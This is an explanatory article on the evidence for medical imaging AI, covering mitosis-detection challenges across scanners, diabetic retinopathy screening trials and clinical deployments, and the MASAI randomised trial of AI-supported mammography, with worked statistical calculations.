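Laboratories scan whole slides with different scanners, whose images vary in colour, sharpness and depth of focus. Pathologists adapt to these differences easily. In *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection* (Aubreville, 2021), networks had an average F1 score of 0.683 on images from the scanner they were trained on, but 0.325 on images from a different scanner.

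The MIDOG challenges (the name stands for "mitosis domain generalization") measure this kind of loss. Participants hand in finished programs and never see the test images. For the first challenge, in 2021, the organisers took breast cancer tissue from 300 patients in Utrecht. The training set covered four scanners, one of them without labels. The final test used 80 patients, 20 for each of four scanners, as reported in *Mitosis domain generalization in histopathology images* by Aubreville, Stathonikos and colleagues (2022):

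| Test scanner | In the training set | F1, ordinary network | F1, winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamamatsu XR | Yes | 0.687 | 0.793 |
| Leica GT 450 | Images without labels | 0.700 | 0.728 |
| 3DHistech Pannoramic 1000 | No | 0.657 | 0.781 |
| Hamamatsu 2.0RS | No | 0.606 | 0.634 |
| All four | | 0.698 | 0.748 |

The winner did almost as well on one new scanner as on the familiar one, but much worse on the other. Some of the difference may come from the patients, because each scanner was used for a different 20 patients. The lower image quality of some scanners may also make mitoses harder for people and programs to recognise.

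The winning team split each training image into coarse variations, which carry most of the colour, and fine structure, then swapped the coarse parts between images so that the network saw the same cells in the colours of several scanners. Other teams converted all images to one standard colouring or used a generative network to imitate other scanners. The organisers' own reference program had a side branch trained to identify the scanner. Training also adjusted the shared layers to make that identification harder, which discourages features that depend on the scanner. The reference program scored 0.718, and only four teams did better.

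The winner scored 0.748 and the runner-up 0.747, both with variants of U-Net. The organisers had marked the mitoses only with boxes, so both teams first used another program to draw outlines to train on. A majority vote of the best four entries and the reference program reached 0.773. With only 80 patients, the winner's true score could be anywhere from about 0.70 to 0.78, so the ranking near the top is not reliable.

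### New tumours and species

Pathologists and vets also count mitoses in many other cancers. In 2022 the organisers supplied training images of six types of human and dog tumour, and tested the programs on 100 patients with ten tumour types, two of them from cats. Aubreville, Stathonikos and colleagues report in *Domain generalization across tumor types, laboratories, and species* (2023) that the best entry scored 0.764.

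Scores depended heavily on the training images. A network trained only on human breast cancer scored 0.74 on human bladder cancer but only 0.23 on breast cancer in dogs and 0.08 on lymphoma in cats, and 0.513 overall. A network of the same basic design, trained on the varied collection with added changes of staining colour, scored 0.714 overall and 0.66 on cat lymphoma, although its training images included no cat tissue. More data did not always help. When the winning team added another public collection in a second track, its score slipped to 0.749, perhaps because other pathologists had labelled those images by different standards.

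To check the labels, Aubreville and colleagues washed the stain out of the test slides and stained the same tissue again with an antibody that marks dividing cells. An expert who viewed both images found 15% more mitoses than the three pathologists had accepted by vote. Most of the additional mitoses were borderline cases, and the pathologists had overlooked only about 1% of them. Against the new labels, the two main pathologists scored 0.736 and 0.700, and all programs found a smaller share of the mitoses than before. The new labels are better evidence, but a single expert made them, and the antibody is unreliable in the earliest and last phases of division.

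### Whole slides and the 2025 results

Until 2022, a pathologist had always picked an active, clean region for the test. A program that searches a whole slide also has to process dead tissue, inflammation, folds, ink and blurred areas. For the latest edition, *Mitosis Detection in the Wild* (2026), Aubreville, Ammeling and colleagues took up to three regions from each of 122 patients with 12 types of tumour. One was the usual active region, one was random and one was difficult, chosen because it contained many objects that resemble mitoses. The averages over all teams were:

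| Region | F1 | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 0.735 | 80.5% | 68.2% |
| Random | 0.638 | 61.4% | 68.5% |
| Difficult | 0.479 | 40.0% | 66.2% |

The programs found about two-thirds of the mitoses everywhere, but the share of their detections that were false rose from 19.5% to 60% in the difficult regions. The organisers report this as a 208% rise in the false positive rate. Part of the increase occurred because the difficult regions contained fewer real mitoses. For the rare mitoses of human glioblastoma, a brain tumour, the median F1 score in difficult regions was 0.01.

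Another segmentation network had the best overall score, 0.740. This was lower than the best score of 2022, but the test was harder. A team's score in active regions did not reliably predict its score in difficult ones, so a hospital could not use the results of the older contests to choose a program for whole slides. Combining several networks raised F1 by 1.5 points on average, and by 2.2 points in difficult regions. Processing each image in several orientations, as IDSIA had done in 2013, added only 0.3 points.

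A second task was to recognise which confirmed cell divisions were abnormal, since abnormal divisions may indicate a more aggressive tumour. The best entry's accuracy averaged 90.8% over the two classes, normal and abnormal. Many leading teams adapted foundation models, which are large networks already trained on huge numbers of images.

### Moving the threshold for a new scanner

Foundation models generalize better to new scanners but are slow. In *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification*, Gao, Kwon and Ramirez (2026) tried to make small convolutional networks generalize as well by training them to reproduce the large models' outputs. They used breast cancer images from three scanners, leaving one scanner out of training at a time. The networks only had to distinguish mitoses from similar cells at marked locations, so their scores aren't comparable with MIDOG's.

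On the new scanner, the best large model scored 0.814. A small network trained on the experts' labels alone scored 0.711, and one trained to imitate the large model scored 0.725. Imitation improved the small network's AUC, but its threshold for flagging cells was wrong for the new scanner. On one scanner it flagged 21% of the cells, although 35% were mitoses.

Gao and colleagues corrected this with a single number b, which they added to the network's raw output z before converting it to a score:

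score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z + b)))

For example, b = 1.2 raises the score of a cell with a raw output of −1 from 0.27 to 0.55. Every cell's raw output shifts by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. The researchers chose b to make the small network's scores agree as closely as possible with the large model's on unlabelled images from the new scanner. This raised F1 from 0.725 to 0.762, as high as they could get with a threshold chosen using the experts' labels, and using just five images worked nearly as well. A somewhat larger and newer convolutional network reached 0.801 with the same correction.

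A laboratory with a new scanner could make such a correction with little effort, but the correction works only if the large model is reliable on that scanner. The experiment covered one type of cancer from one hospital and left out the folds, ink and dead tissue that caused the most trouble in 2025.

### What has reached routine pathology

Some hospitals now scan slides routinely. Utrecht, for instance, digitises all its slides, so it can use image-analysis software without extra preparation. Aubreville and colleagues consider mitosis detection in active regions robust across tumour types, but advise against using current programs on whole slides without specific validation.

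Software for finding cancer in prostate biopsies reached the market sooner. In September 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised Paige Prostate, the first AI product for pathology to pass its review. After a pathologist has examined a slide on screen, the software marks the spot most likely to contain cancer if it finds anything suspicious. The pathologist then looks again and makes the diagnosis.

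In the study behind the authorisation, 16 pathologists each assessed 527 slide images, 171 of which showed cancer, with and without the software. With the software, average sensitivity rose from 89.5% to 96.8%, meaning each pathologist detected about 12 more cancerous slides on average. The FDA found no effect on the reading of benign slides. This is more useful evidence than a contest score because it measures the pathologist and the software together. However, nearly a third of the slides showed cancer, and the study did not test whether patients received better final diagnoses, which are usually based on several biopsies. The original authorisation also covered images from only one model of scanner.

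## Diabetic eye disease and the step from test scores to clinics

Unlike Paige Prostate, which leaves the diagnosis to a pathologist, some systems that screen for diabetic eye disease decide without a doctor whether a patient needs to see a specialist. The task suits a network because it ends in one yes-or-no decision and large screening services have stored many thousands of graded photographs. Networks matched specialists on such photographs in 2016, but clinics then ran into problems that had not shown up in the test scores.

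### The disease, the photograph and the referral

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. The vessels bulge, leak or close up. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, appears in photographs as tiny red dots (microaneurysms), patches of blood and yellowish fatty deposits (exudates). In the most advanced stage, proliferative retinopathy, fragile new vessels grow and may bleed into the eye. Fluid can also cause swelling (macular oedema) in the macula, the part of the retina that provides sharp vision. About 30% of people with diabetes have some retinopathy, according to *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*, a 2026 review in Retinal Physician.

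Treatment works best early, when patients usually notice no symptoms, so people with diabetes need regular checks. A nurse or technician photographs each retina, sometimes after widening the pupil with eye drops, and a trained grader rates the retinopathy as absent, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative. Under most guidelines, patients with no or mild retinopathy come back after a year and those with moderate retinopathy after six months. Patients with severe retinopathy or macular oedema should see a specialist within weeks or months.

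Most researchers set the threshold for referral at moderate retinopathy, so "referable" retinopathy means moderate or worse retinopathy, macular oedema or both. Missing a proliferative case is far more dangerous than missing a moderate one, which the next yearly photograph may still reveal in time if the patient comes back. In the United States, fewer than two-thirds of adults with diabetes get eye checks as often as recommended.

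### Google's test of 2016

In *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm* (2016), Gulshan, Peng and colleagues trained a convolutional network at Google on 128,175 retinal photographs from EyePACS, a US screening service, and three Indian eye hospitals. Each photograph received three to seven grades from a group of 54 ophthalmologists and senior trainees. The network was a standard design with 22 million weights, pretrained on ImageNet and not explicitly programmed to look for microaneurysms or exudates. The final score averaged the outputs of ten such networks. In a side experiment, accuracy stopped improving at about 60,000 training images.

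The researchers tested the system on two sets of photographs. EyePACS-1 has 9,963 images from the same screening service that supplied many of the training images. Messidor-2 has 1,748 images from three French hospitals that had no part in the training, so only the Messidor-2 test is clearly external validation. The reference standard was the majority vote of eight ophthalmologists for the first set and seven for the second.

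The AUC was 0.991 on EyePACS-1 and 0.990 on Messidor-2. Gulshan and colleagues had also chosen two thresholds in advance, using only development images. The higher one approximated the ophthalmologists' specificity of about 98%, and the lower one aimed at the high sensitivity that screening requires:

| Test set | Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| EyePACS-1 | Higher | 90.3% | 98.1% |
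| EyePACS-1 | Lower | 97.5% | 93.4% |
| Messidor-2 | Higher | 87.0% | 98.5% |
| Messidor-2 | Lower | 96.1% | 93.9% |

On EyePACS-1, the lower threshold cut misses from 66 to about 17 of 683 referable images but raised false alarms from 150 to about 535. At that threshold, only a little more than half of the flagged images were referable.

The reference standard was better than a single doctor's opinion but far from certain. All eight ophthalmologists agreed on only 19.6% of the referable images in EyePACS-1, and images with retinopathy too subtle for most of them to see counted as healthy. The standard was also weak for macular oedema, because an ordinary photograph doesn't show how thick the retina is and the graders had to infer swelling from exudates near the macula. If the algorithm missed swelling in an eye without exudates, the study would not have counted it as an error.

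The figures in the table also exclude 1,158 EyePACS-1 images that the ophthalmologists could not fully grade, nearly 12% of the set. In a second analysis, Gulshan and colleagues counted unreadable images as cases for referral and had the network flag them too. The AUC fell to 0.974, and at the lower threshold specificity fell from 93.4% to 84.0%, raising false alarms from 535 to about 1,270. The network probably rejected many photographs that the ophthalmologists could read.

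### The IDx-DR trial

A test on stored photographs doesn't show whether staff at an ordinary practice can take usable ones. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues tested this in 2017 with 900 people at ten US primary care practices (*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, 2018). Their system, IDx-DR, uses one program to check photograph quality within seconds and another to look for disease. Unlike Google's network, the second program has separate detectors for different kinds of damage. Convolutional networks detect most kinds, an older filter-based method detects microaneurysms, and a further program combines the findings into a decision.

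All the participants had diabetes but no known retinopathy. The operators were existing staff who had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. They took two photographs of each eye. If the software rejected the images, they could try up to three times, then widen the pupils with drops and try up to three times more. About 76% of the participants needed no drops.

Next, a certified photographer took wider, stereoscopic photographs of the same eyes and made an OCT scan, which uses light to measure the thickness of the retina. Three readers at a specialised centre in Wisconsin graded the photographs without knowing the software's results. IDx, the manufacturer, paid for the trial, but an outside company held the locked software so that IDx could neither change it nor see results early. Partway through, the practices began recruiting people with high blood sugar to find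 enough patients with diabetic eye disease.

The targets, which the researchers had discussed with the FDA, were a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 82.5% for detecting retinopathy beyond the mild stage, macular oedema or both. IDx-DR flagged 173 of the 198 patients with such disease (87.4%) and correctly gave a negative result for 556 of the 621 without it (89.5%). The official results, a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, come from a statistical model that corrects the specificity for the change in recruitment.

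Both results exceeded their targets, but the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true sensitivity could be below the 85% target. For the less strict formal test, the researchers had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%, and they did so comfortably.

An almost identical version had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory collection. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop to the trial's stricter reference standard, less experienced photographers and less selected patients. The system still flagged all 16 patients with proliferative retinopathy and 16 of the 19 whose OCT scans showed swelling in the centre of the macula. The readers had recognised only six of these 19 from the photographs, so a reference standard based on photographs alone, like Google's, can miss much of the macular oedema.

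The trial did not compare the software with ophthalmologists. Abràmoff and colleagues cite older studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly detected 33%, 34% or 73% of cases, judged by a similar standard. The software's 87% is higher, but the older studies involved different patients.

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR under its procedure for new types of device. IDx-DR was the first system authorised in any field of medicine to give a diagnostic result without a doctor interpreting the image. The manufacturer now sells it as LumineticsCore.

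### What unreadable images do to the score

The IDx-DR trial gives enough detail to calculate how much unreadable images matter. The reading centre had graded 852 patients, and for 33 of them the software still rejected the photographs after all the attempts. Ten of these 33 had disease that called for a referral and 23 did not. The published accuracy leaves all 33 out. A clinic has to do something with them, and its choice changes the result:

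| What happens to the 33 patients | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| The study leaves them out | 173/198 = 87.4% | 556/621 = 89.5% |
| The clinic refers them all | 183/208 = 88.0% | 556/644 = 86.3% |
| The clinic refers none of them | 173/208 = 83.2% | 579/644 = 89.9% |

If the clinic refers nobody with unreadable photographs, it misses ten more patients with the disease and falls below the 85% target. If it refers all of them, it catches those ten but also sends 23 people to a specialist unnecessarily. Results that exclude these patients show neither the missed cases nor the unnecessary referrals.

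The effect is small here because repeated attempts and eye drops left fewer than 4% of patients without a result. It grows quickly where photographs are worse. If one healthy patient in five has unreadable photographs and the clinic refers all such patients, specificity cannot exceed 80%, however good the network is.

Forty patients also lacked a reference standard because the reading centre could not complete their grading. Abràmoff and colleagues calculated that in the worst case, with the software wrong about all 40, its sensitivity would be 80.7% and its specificity 89.8%. More studies should publish such a calculation.

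Recent studies still leave patients out. In a national evaluation in China, the system could grade photographs from 40,665 of about 47,000 patients, leaving roughly one in seven without a result. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, a 2025 review, gives the system's sensitivity as 83.3% and specificity as 92.5%. *Ocular Factors Affecting AI Diagnosis in Diabetic Retinopathy Screening for Resource-Limited Regions* (2026) covers 1,847 Chinese patients, 5.4% of whom did not complete the photography. The researchers then excluded 3.0% of the remaining eyes for poor image quality before calculating accuracy.

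An incompatible camera can be enough to exclude patients from automated grading. *Comparison of Validity and Reliability of Manual Consensus Grading vs. Automated AI* (2025), a pilot study in Oslo with 153 participants, excluded 25 because the EyeArt software could not process images taken with a wide-field camera.

A skilled photographer can raise a system's score. In *Diagnostic Accuracy and Real-Life Advantages of the MONA.health Artificial Intelligence Software* (2026), the system reached a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 99.81% for referable retinopathy. One experienced eye nurse took all the photographs, so a practice with newly trained staff should expect lower accuracy.

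### Eleven clinics in Thailand

Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for some 4.5 million people with diabetes. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images away, and results could take up to ten weeks. Google's system was meant to return one in ten minutes. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) had reported that the system did well on stored Thai photographs, but all 25,326 images in that test were readable.

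Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, watched and interviewed nurses who used the system at eleven clinics over eight months. The system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an MIT Technology Review article about the study. Its designers had set it to reject any image below a certain quality, and some nurses screened dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light.

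At first, patients whose photographs were rejected were referred to a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Nurses found this frustrating when they could see no sign of disease in the rejected image, and some spent time retaking or editing photographs. The strict quality limit protected the system's accuracy by excluding difficult cases, which left patients and specialists to deal with them.

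The internet connection also caused delays, because the software ran on distant servers and the clinics had to upload every image. The network's accuracy on readable images does not measure these delays. One nurse reported that patients had been waiting since six in the morning and that the clinic had screened only ten of them in two hours.

During the study, Google's team changed the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed unreadable images together with the patient's records before anyone decided on a referral (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). This saved patients some needless journeys but took up the time of the specialists, whose workload the system was supposed to reduce. The immediate results also allowed nurses to refer an ill patient at once, and one nurse had screened 1,000 patients on her own.

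In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. They measured how accurately the system detected sight-threatening retinopathy, which the interviews and observation at eleven clinics could not establish. The system's sensitivity was 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for the regional retina specialists who checked the same images. Specificity was practically equal, at 95.4% for the system and 95.5% for the specialists. A panel of other retina specialists supplied the reference standard.

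This is much better evidence than a test on stored images, because the system gave its advice while the patient was in the clinic. But a specialist reviewed every image as a safety measure, so the system did not work alone. The study also excluded people whose eyes the staff could not photograph. The clinics referred 2,412 patients (31.5%) because of retinopathy, unreadable images or poor eyesight. According to Retinal Physician's review, the system rejected between 8% and 39% of the images for poor quality. This range suggests that the problem Beede and colleagues had observed varied greatly between clinics.

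### Different systems on the same patients

Each of these studies tested one product, usually with the manufacturer's funding. *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study* (Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues, 2021) compared seven systems that were already in clinical use or had regulatory approval, using 311,604 images from 23,724 US veterans. Each system processed all the images and was supposed to flag any patient with retinopathy of any degree or with unreadable photographs. Measured against the original grades, sensitivity ranged from 51.0% to 85.9% and specificity from 60.4% to 83.7%.

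Some of these figures are low because the veterans' health service, unusually, refers patients with even mild retinopathy. A single microaneurysm can decide such a case, and many other health systems refer only from the moderate stage. Lee and colleagues therefore had experts regrade the images from 735 screening visits. On readable images with moderate or worse retinopathy, the service's own graders had missed no cases, and three of the seven systems did about as well. One of the others missed 25.6% of the proliferative cases. The published percentages fit 11 misses out of 43, which is a small sample, but the result is alarming because delay is most dangerous at this stage.

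The veterans were screened at two hospitals, and 16.2% of the visits in Seattle produced unreadable images, compared with 2.5% in Atlanta. The Atlanta hospital routinely widened every patient's pupils with eye drops, trained its technicians extensively and had them retake poor photographs. Most systems performed better there. A clinic could therefore gain more from eye drops and training than from a different network, although the two groups of patients also differed in other ways.

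Lee and colleagues kept the products anonymous to encourage companies to take part, but only five of the 23 they invited did. If the more confident companies were more likely to accept, products across the market may perform worse than these results suggest. Because the products are anonymous, buyers also cannot find out which one missed the proliferative cases.

*Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (2025), by Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, is the largest comparison since then, and it names the products. It tested eight systems on 202,886 screening visits in north-east London. Sensitivity ranged from 83.7% to 98.7% for referable retinopathy and from 95.8% to 99.5% for proliferative retinopathy. The service's first-line human graders recognised 96.4% of the active proliferative cases. No system had a gap like the one in the veterans'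 study. The English service routinely widens patients' pupils, which probably helped, but the products were also several years newer.

The systems differed much more in false alarms than in sensitivity. Among people with no visible retinopathy, the weakest system flagged 61.4% and the best 4.3%. If England used such software to sort the photographs of the 2.2 million people it screens each year, the best system would spare human graders from reviewing photographs from about 77% of visits and the worst only 26%, according to Retinal Physician.

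Rudnicka and colleagues conclude that the systems performed equitably across age, sex, ethnicity and deprivation, and their data support this for the more dangerous stages of retinopathy. For milder retinopathy with signs of disease in the macula, sensitivity varied more between groups, and at least one system's false-alarm rate differed by as much as 44 percentage points between groups. A false alarm in this service leads only to a human check of the photographs, but in a practice without graders it would mean an unnecessary trip to a specialist.

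Manufacturers have continued to run their own trials. In *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) present three prospective studies, with more than 1,200 patients, of AEYE-DS, one of three systems with US permission. The maker of IDx-DR has tested a successor at eight US practices with a cheaper handheld camera. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* notes that this camera takes one image per eye instead of two, with less contrast and a smaller view of the retina. More practices could afford the camera, but the software would miss any disease outside the smaller view.

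### Scale of use and liability

More than 1,000 US clinics have used IDx-DR, according to its manufacturer. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a 2026 article, repeats this figure. Singapore uses a system called SELENA+ nationally, and people check some of the results. Scotland introduced automated sorting in 2011, before the breakthrough of convolutional networks. A newer network, tested there on eleven years of stored images, had a sensitivity of 96.6% and could have reduced manual grading to about 44% of visits. The other national and regional programmes in Europe have not yet widely adopted such software.

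A system that works without a doctor raises the question of who is responsible for a missed diagnosis. The manufacturer of IDx-DR accepts liability by contract in place of the clinicians. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls this arrangement exceptional, so a clinic that buys another product cannot assume the same protection. Even with a contract, the manufacturer and clinic may dispute who is liable for events outside the software, for example if the clinic never passes on a referral or ignores a message that the images are unreadable.

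The FDA authorised IDx-DR to detect only diabetic retinopathy and macular oedema, so a patient who passes may wrongly conclude that both eyes are healthy. In the 2018 trial, the reading centre found 11 patients with an enlarged hollow in the optic nerve, a possible sign of glaucoma, and IDx-DR passed six of them. It also passed 13 of 26 patients with signs that can indicate macular degeneration. None of these results was an error at its authorised task, but an ophthalmologist might well have noticed the signs. Patients therefore need to know that the test doesn't replace a full eye examination.

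Software that only sorts images for human graders can still raise the question of liability. In the workflow that British researchers evaluated, people check every image that the software flags but only a random 10% of those it passes, so for the other 90% of passed patients the software's result is in effect final. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong, can also affect graders who see the software's result.

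### Follow-up care and blindness

A correct referral helps only if the patient sees a specialist and receives treatment. Few studies have followed patients that far. *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* (2026) notes that most of the evidence still concerns diagnostic accuracy.

The clearest result so far comes from a randomised trial of young people with diabetes. All of those offered an AI test during their diabetes appointment completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of those given an ordinary referral to an eye care provider. Retinal Physician describes this as evidence that AI can improve care. The trial is strong evidence that testing on the spot reaches more people, since they don't have to make a second appointment. But the AI test was the examination, so the 100% doesn't mean that everyone with retinopathy then saw a specialist. A 2025 review that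 combined several studies did find that AI screening increases attendance at follow-up appointments.

The benefit remains less certain in Thailand. Yuan and Lee (2022), in *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, a comment on the Thai trial, call higher attendance after an immediate result "implied but unproven". They add that patients who follow the advice may still find no specialist available. The country has 200 retinal specialists, so a system that finds more disease could simply lengthen the queue for treatment.

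None of the studies described here measured whether AI screening prevented blindness. Such a study would be slow and expensive, because retinopathy usually takes years to destroy sight and most people screened never go blind from it. Researchers would have to follow many patients, including those whose photographs were unreadable and those the software did not flag.

The best indication that screening prevents blindness comes from England, where people graded the retinal images. The national programme began in 2003, and by 2009–2010 diabetic retinopathy was no longer the leading cause of certified blindness among working-age adults, for the first time in at least five decades. This before-and-after comparison has no control group, and better diabetes treatment may have contributed. The programme also provided invitations, quality checks and a route to treatment, which a practice would still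 need after installing a camera and a convolutional network.

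## Breast screening and the randomised trial in Sweden

US breast clinics adopted an earlier kind of image-reading software much faster than Europe's eye-screening programmes have adopted theirs. The clinics were using it on most patients before large studies had shown whether it made doctors more accurate.

### Computer-aided detection in US clinics

A mammogram is a set of X-ray images of the breasts, usually two of each. Screening programmes invite women without symptoms to have mammograms so that radiologists can find cancers early, and recall women with suspicious images for further tests. Computer-aided detection (CAD) marks suspicious spots on the images, and the radiologist decides whether they matter. The first CAD systems relied mostly on hand-designed features.

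The FDA approved the first computer-aided detection (CAD) system for mammograms in 1998. Fewer than 5% of clinics adopted CAD at first, according to *Artificial Intelligence for the Future Radiology Diagnostic Service*. Then Medicare, the US public insurance for older people, began paying more for mammograms read with CAD. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* reports that by 2008 clinics used CAD for 74% of mammograms.

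The same review reports that Fenton and colleagues studied community clinics between 1998 and 2002 and found that radiologists were less accurate overall with CAD. It also cites a 2011 study which found that CAD increased recalls without raising sensitivity. One of the largest comparisons covered 271 radiologists and 323,973 women between 2003 and 2009. *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms* gives the sensitivity as 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, and the specificity as 91.6% with CAD and 91.4% without it.

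The study had not randomly assigned radiologists to use CAD, so other differences between clinics may have affected these results. Still, a study of that size should have shown a large benefit if there was one. Fewer than one screening mammogram in a hundred shows cancer, so nearly all of CAD's marks are false alarms. A radiologist who has dismissed hundreds of them may dismiss a correct one too, which may partly explain the results.

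### Test results before the trials

Convolutional networks revived hopes for such software. In 2020, McKinney and colleagues at Google reported in *Nature* that their system made fewer errors on stored mammograms than the radiologists who had first read them. Its rate of missed cancers was 9.4 percentage points lower on US images and 2.7 points lower on British ones, and its rate of false alarms was 5.7 and 1.2 points lower, respectively.

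A 2021 review of test accuracy studies by Freeman and colleagues, published in the *BMJ*, included three large studies that compared software with the original radiologists' decisions. In these studies, 34 of 36 systems were less accurate than a single radiologist, and all 36 were less accurate than two or more radiologists together. The systems did better in small laboratory studies, which Freeman and colleagues considered unreliable. They found no study that had measured accuracy in actual screening.

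When researchers test software on stored mammograms, they often can't tell whether it was right to flag an image that radiologists had passed, because nobody recalled the woman for a biopsy. They also can't see how a radiologist would have reacted to the flag. A trial in a working screening programme can answer both questions.

### The MASAI trial

Kristina Lång of Lund University led the first randomised trial of AI-supported breast screening, called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to AI-supported mammogram reading or to a control group. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) give the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They excluded 19 women, which left 53,043 in the AI group and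 52,872 in the control group.

Two radiologists read each mammogram in the control group. Most European programmes use this double reading, which raises sensitivity by 5% to 15% over a single reading, according to *Improved Cancer Detection Using Artificial Intelligence*.

In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on the images. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist then read each examination that scored 1 to 9, and two read each one that scored 10. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes Transpara as based on a convolutional network. Transpara's developers had trained and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries.

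The radiologists still made every decision, so MASAI compared two ways of organising their work rather than a network with a doctor. An interim safety analysis covered the first 80,033 women. In it, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052), according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review. In the whole trial, they found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it (6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000), which is the 29% increase the researchers reported in 2025.

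The AI procedure also cut the number of readings by 44%, from two per mammogram to about 1.1. Most women in the AI group therefore had their mammograms read by only one radiologist. If the program gave a cancer a low score, only that radiologist had a chance to notice it. The number of cancers found at screening doesn't measure how often the program and the radiologist both missed one.

### Interval cancers and the 20% margin

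Interval cancers are those found after a negative screening and before the next one. They tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening. Some grow so fast that the earlier mammogram showed nothing, while others were already visible but radiologists missed them. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancer and found visible signs in 37 (31.1%). Better reading of visible signs could therefore have prevented at most about a third of these interval cancers.

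Over two years, MASAI recorded 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. The ratio of the two rates is 0.88. Because the counts are small, chance could easily have moved this ratio up or down. An approximate 95% confidence interval comes from the logarithm of the ratio:

ln(0.88) ± 1.96 · √(1/82 + 1/93) = −0.13 ± 0.30

Converting the two ends back gives 0.65 and 1.18, the same limits Gommers and colleagues published. The true effect of the AI procedure could plausibly be anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

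MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin set in advance. This design suits a method that saves work, because a hospital may want it even if it is no more accurate. The margin in MASAI was 20%, so the upper limit of the confidence interval for the ratio of interval cancer rates had to stay below 1.20. A 20% increase over the control group's rate would mean about 19 more interval cancers among 53,000 women. Whether saving radiologists' time justifies that risk is a value judgement.

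The trial narrowly passed its main test, with an upper limit of 1.18. By the formula above, 84 interval cancers in the AI group instead of 82 would have raised the limit to about 1.21, and the trial would have failed.

Many headlines reported a reduction in cancers that the trial did not establish. The Lancet's press release, reproduced in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), announced a 12% reduction in cancer diagnoses in the years after screening. Hall (2026), in *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI*, wrote of "significant decreases" in interval cancers. The counts in the trial differed by about 12%, but if the two procedures were equally good, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 40% of the time (p = 0.41). For the same ratio to be statistically significant, the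 trial would have needed about five times as many women, more than half a million.

The press release also stressed that fewer of the interval cancers in the AI group were dangerous. The AI group had 75 invasive interval cancers compared with 89 in the control group, 38 that were larger than two centimetres or otherwise advanced compared with 48, and 43 of the more aggressive subtypes compared with 59. These differences are encouraging, but Gommers and colleagues report them only descriptively. Even for the aggressive subtypes, the formula gives a 95% interval for the ratio of about 0.49 to 1.08, which includes 1, the value for no effect.

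### Sensitivity and overdiagnosis

Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and this difference was statistically significant (p = 0.031). Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. To calculate sensitivity, the researchers divided the cancers found at screening by all cancers found at screening or in the interval afterwards:

- AI group: 338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5%
- Control group: 262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8%

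After two years, the totals were 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the control group. Because the women were assigned at random, both groups should have had about the same number of tumours. A gap of 65 is larger than chance would usually produce, so the control group probably still had dozens of undetected tumours at that point.

If those tumours were going to cause illness later, the AI procedure found similar ones early. But some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have caused symptoms. Finding one of these is called overdiagnosis, and it exposes a woman to surgery, radiation or drugs that do not benefit her.

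Overdiagnosis makes sensitivity look better. Suppose a new method found the control group's 262 screen-detected cancers plus 65 harmless ones, and missed all 93 interval cancers. Its sensitivity would be 327/420, or 77.9%, which is 4 points higher than the control group's, although no woman would be better off. The rise in sensitivity in MASAI therefore can't by itself show that women benefited.

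In-situ cancers, which have not spread beyond the duct or gland where they began, cause the most concern because many never become invasive. Sensitivity for these was 90.7% with AI and 91.8% without it, according to Allegretto, in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. Seven interval cancers in the AI group and four in the control group were not invasive. Together, these figures imply that screening found 68 in-situ cancers with AI and 45 without it. Sensitivity hardly changed because in-situ cancers seldom come to light between screenings, regardless of how many screening misses.

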